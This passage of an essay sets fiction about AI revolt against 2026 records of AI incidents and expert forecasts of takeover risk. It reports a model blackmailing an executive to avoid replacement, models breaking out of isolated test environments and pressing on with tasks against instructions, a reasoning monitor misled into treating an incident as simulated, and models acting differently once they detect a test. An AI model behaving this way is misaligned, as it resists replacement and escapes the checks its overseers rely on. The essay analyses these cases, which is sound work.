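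People have mostly steered real armed robots. In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade attacked Russian positions north of Kharkiv with ground robots and flying drones but no infantry. Soldiers operated the machines remotely. By 2025 Ukraine was also using drones that could fly the last stretch to a target by themselves if jamming cut off the pilot, and software that let a few drones coordinate an attack after a person had chosen the target.

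Jamming gives armies a strong reason to automate more of the work, so the drones in use at the end of 2026 are probably more autonomous than these examples. The drones in these examples are still very different from Dick's claws, because a person picks the target and the factory that makes them doesn't redesign them by itself.

Robots also remain harder to build than chatbots. Robohub, a robotics news site, reported in November 2026 that a major review of AI had listed AI with a body among the field's open grand challenges. That month it also covered research on robot swarms that learn in simulation and can still do what they learned when run as real machines.

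The machines' motives in some stories fit the record much better than those in others. Nothing in Anthropic's four cases resembles SHODAN's contempt or the robots' manifesto in *R.U.R.* The models kept working on a task they had been set, past the point where anyone wanted them to. Williamson's humanoids and Saberhagen's berserkers do the same on a much larger scale. Even in the test where a model blackmailed an executive to avoid replacement, it had been given a goal and a threat to that goal.

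Ken Archer and Nobel Suhendra, in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (2026), think even this concedes too much. They say the idea of a rogue AI is contradictory because it requires a machine intelligent enough to outwit everyone but too stupid to see that it is taking an order to absurd lengths. A truly general intelligence, they argue, would ask what the order was for. They think language models continue whatever plot they are in and can't question it, so the incidents show the limits of the models' intelligence.

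Anthropic's table of reminders fits this description quite well, since the model's own recent activity soon outweighed an instruction. But a machine can, without contradiction, understand perfectly well what people want and not act on it. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made this point at the Toronto lectures when he called being intelligent and wanting what we want "two very different things". When Anthropic's researchers made it more obvious that the situation was real, Mythos 5 admitted this more often and still carried on, so failing to notice can't have been the whole problem.

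Hermann's view that machines have no intentions is hard to test, and may not matter much here. She is right that people were part of the cause, since somebody misconfigured the exercise and a company chose to run it without the usual safeguards. But no government or corporation wanted the break-ins, so they don't fit her list of real risks, in which people use AI against other people.

### Numbers, warnings and setting

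Each of Anthropic's four incidents involved a single copy of a model working alone, so none resembled a swarm or an army. OpenAI's case may come closer. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, Anthropic (2026) mentions OpenAI's disclosure that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. But breaking out is not the same as organising a revolt, and two companies' tests are too little evidence to show what large numbers of AI systems would do together.

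Fiction has done best at showing how warnings are misread. Čapek's managers treat Robot's Cramp as a breakdown, and the crew of Citadel Station can't find the common cause of their faults. Anthropic had seen and written about milder recklessness and biased reasoning in its earlier models, but its tests before release did not show that the problem was this severe. Its first search of the records found three incidents and missed the fourth, which happened in January 2026 and came to light in August.

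Anthropic tried a monitor that reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, and one result would have fit Hogan's fiction. The monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated.

Testing is also difficult because real models can detect a test and behave differently. Dyer didn't face this problem on Janus, because Spartacus didn't know it was in an experiment. In Anthropic's simulated copy of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 did serious harm in about 80% of runs. Two newer models did so in about 30%, but only after stating that the situation was simulated. They were right, so it is hard to know what they would do in a real situation.

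The setting of these tests was nearly the reverse of the usual story, in which people are shut in. The model was supposed to be isolated, and the damage happened because the isolation had a gap. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. Nobody's air supply depended on the model, and the Mythos 5 run ended when it reached its time limit.

The station may still be a fair picture of a society that depends on AI and can't easily stop using it, which is what Hogan meant by TITAN. Whether people are building such a society depends on how hospitals, banks and power grids use AI, which a few misconfigured exercises can't show.

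### How likely experts think a takeover is

Wells quotes Christiano calling an AI takeover within three years "something like a coin flip" if AI development continues as fast as possible. In *Paul Christiano* (2026), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he put the risk over the next year closer to 10% than to 1%, or significantly higher if developers race ahead without precautions. He was head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he was speaking for himself. He also wants AI companies to stop improving their training methods until they can keep thieves out. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that he admits this view is not widely held.

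Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, start from some of the same premises. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they think people and organisations change slowly, and that this will limit how fast AI can transform society. They would spread effort over many defences, not just making the AI itself behave, and they think the most neglected is society's ability to absorb shocks.

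They also doubt that AI can yet do open-ended research. In their first trials, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers AI agents had written. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to treating AI as something like a separate species, which is roughly how *R.U.R.* treats it.

The two sides seem to disagree mainly about what would happen after somebody built an extremely capable AI. If it needed the cooperation of ministries, factories and armies, those slow institutions would hold it back, and people would have time to react. The AI Christiano describes avoids this delay by recruiting some of the people in those institutions. Either side could be right, and the break-ins don't show which, because no one in those tests was trying to defend a country.

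Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, found a similar division more widely. They used language models to extract the reasoning from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. Of 209 conclusions about whether AI threatens human existence, 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. Opposing speakers disagreed mostly about what would happen next and what would cause it, and rarely about present facts.

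Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher, expected countermeasures to keep pace with hostile AI, with each person's AI assistant blocking it much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, compared permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. Podcast guests are not a fair sample of experts, so the counts can't show what most experts think. Few of the AI researchers surveyed in 2024 named a risk to human existence as their greatest worry, but the survey is two years old, and those who named a different worry may still consider this one serious.

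### Which parts of the story hold up

The record supports two features of the usual story. Machines can do harm by pursuing a task too far, without any ill will, and the people in charge can see early signs and underestimate them. The record also shows that machines don't need robot bodies to do harm, and it contains no example of machines that hate people. "With Folded Hands" is a better fictional guide to the incidents of 2026 than *The Terminator*, although its machines are humanoid robots.

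We can't yet check the siege itself against real events, because no real AI is known to have held out against people who knew what it was doing and were determined to switch it off. Mythos 5 usually stopped when somebody had just reminded it of the rules, which Spartacus would not have done. But it stopped less often once even a few steps had passed since the reminder, and in the real incident nobody was there to remind it.
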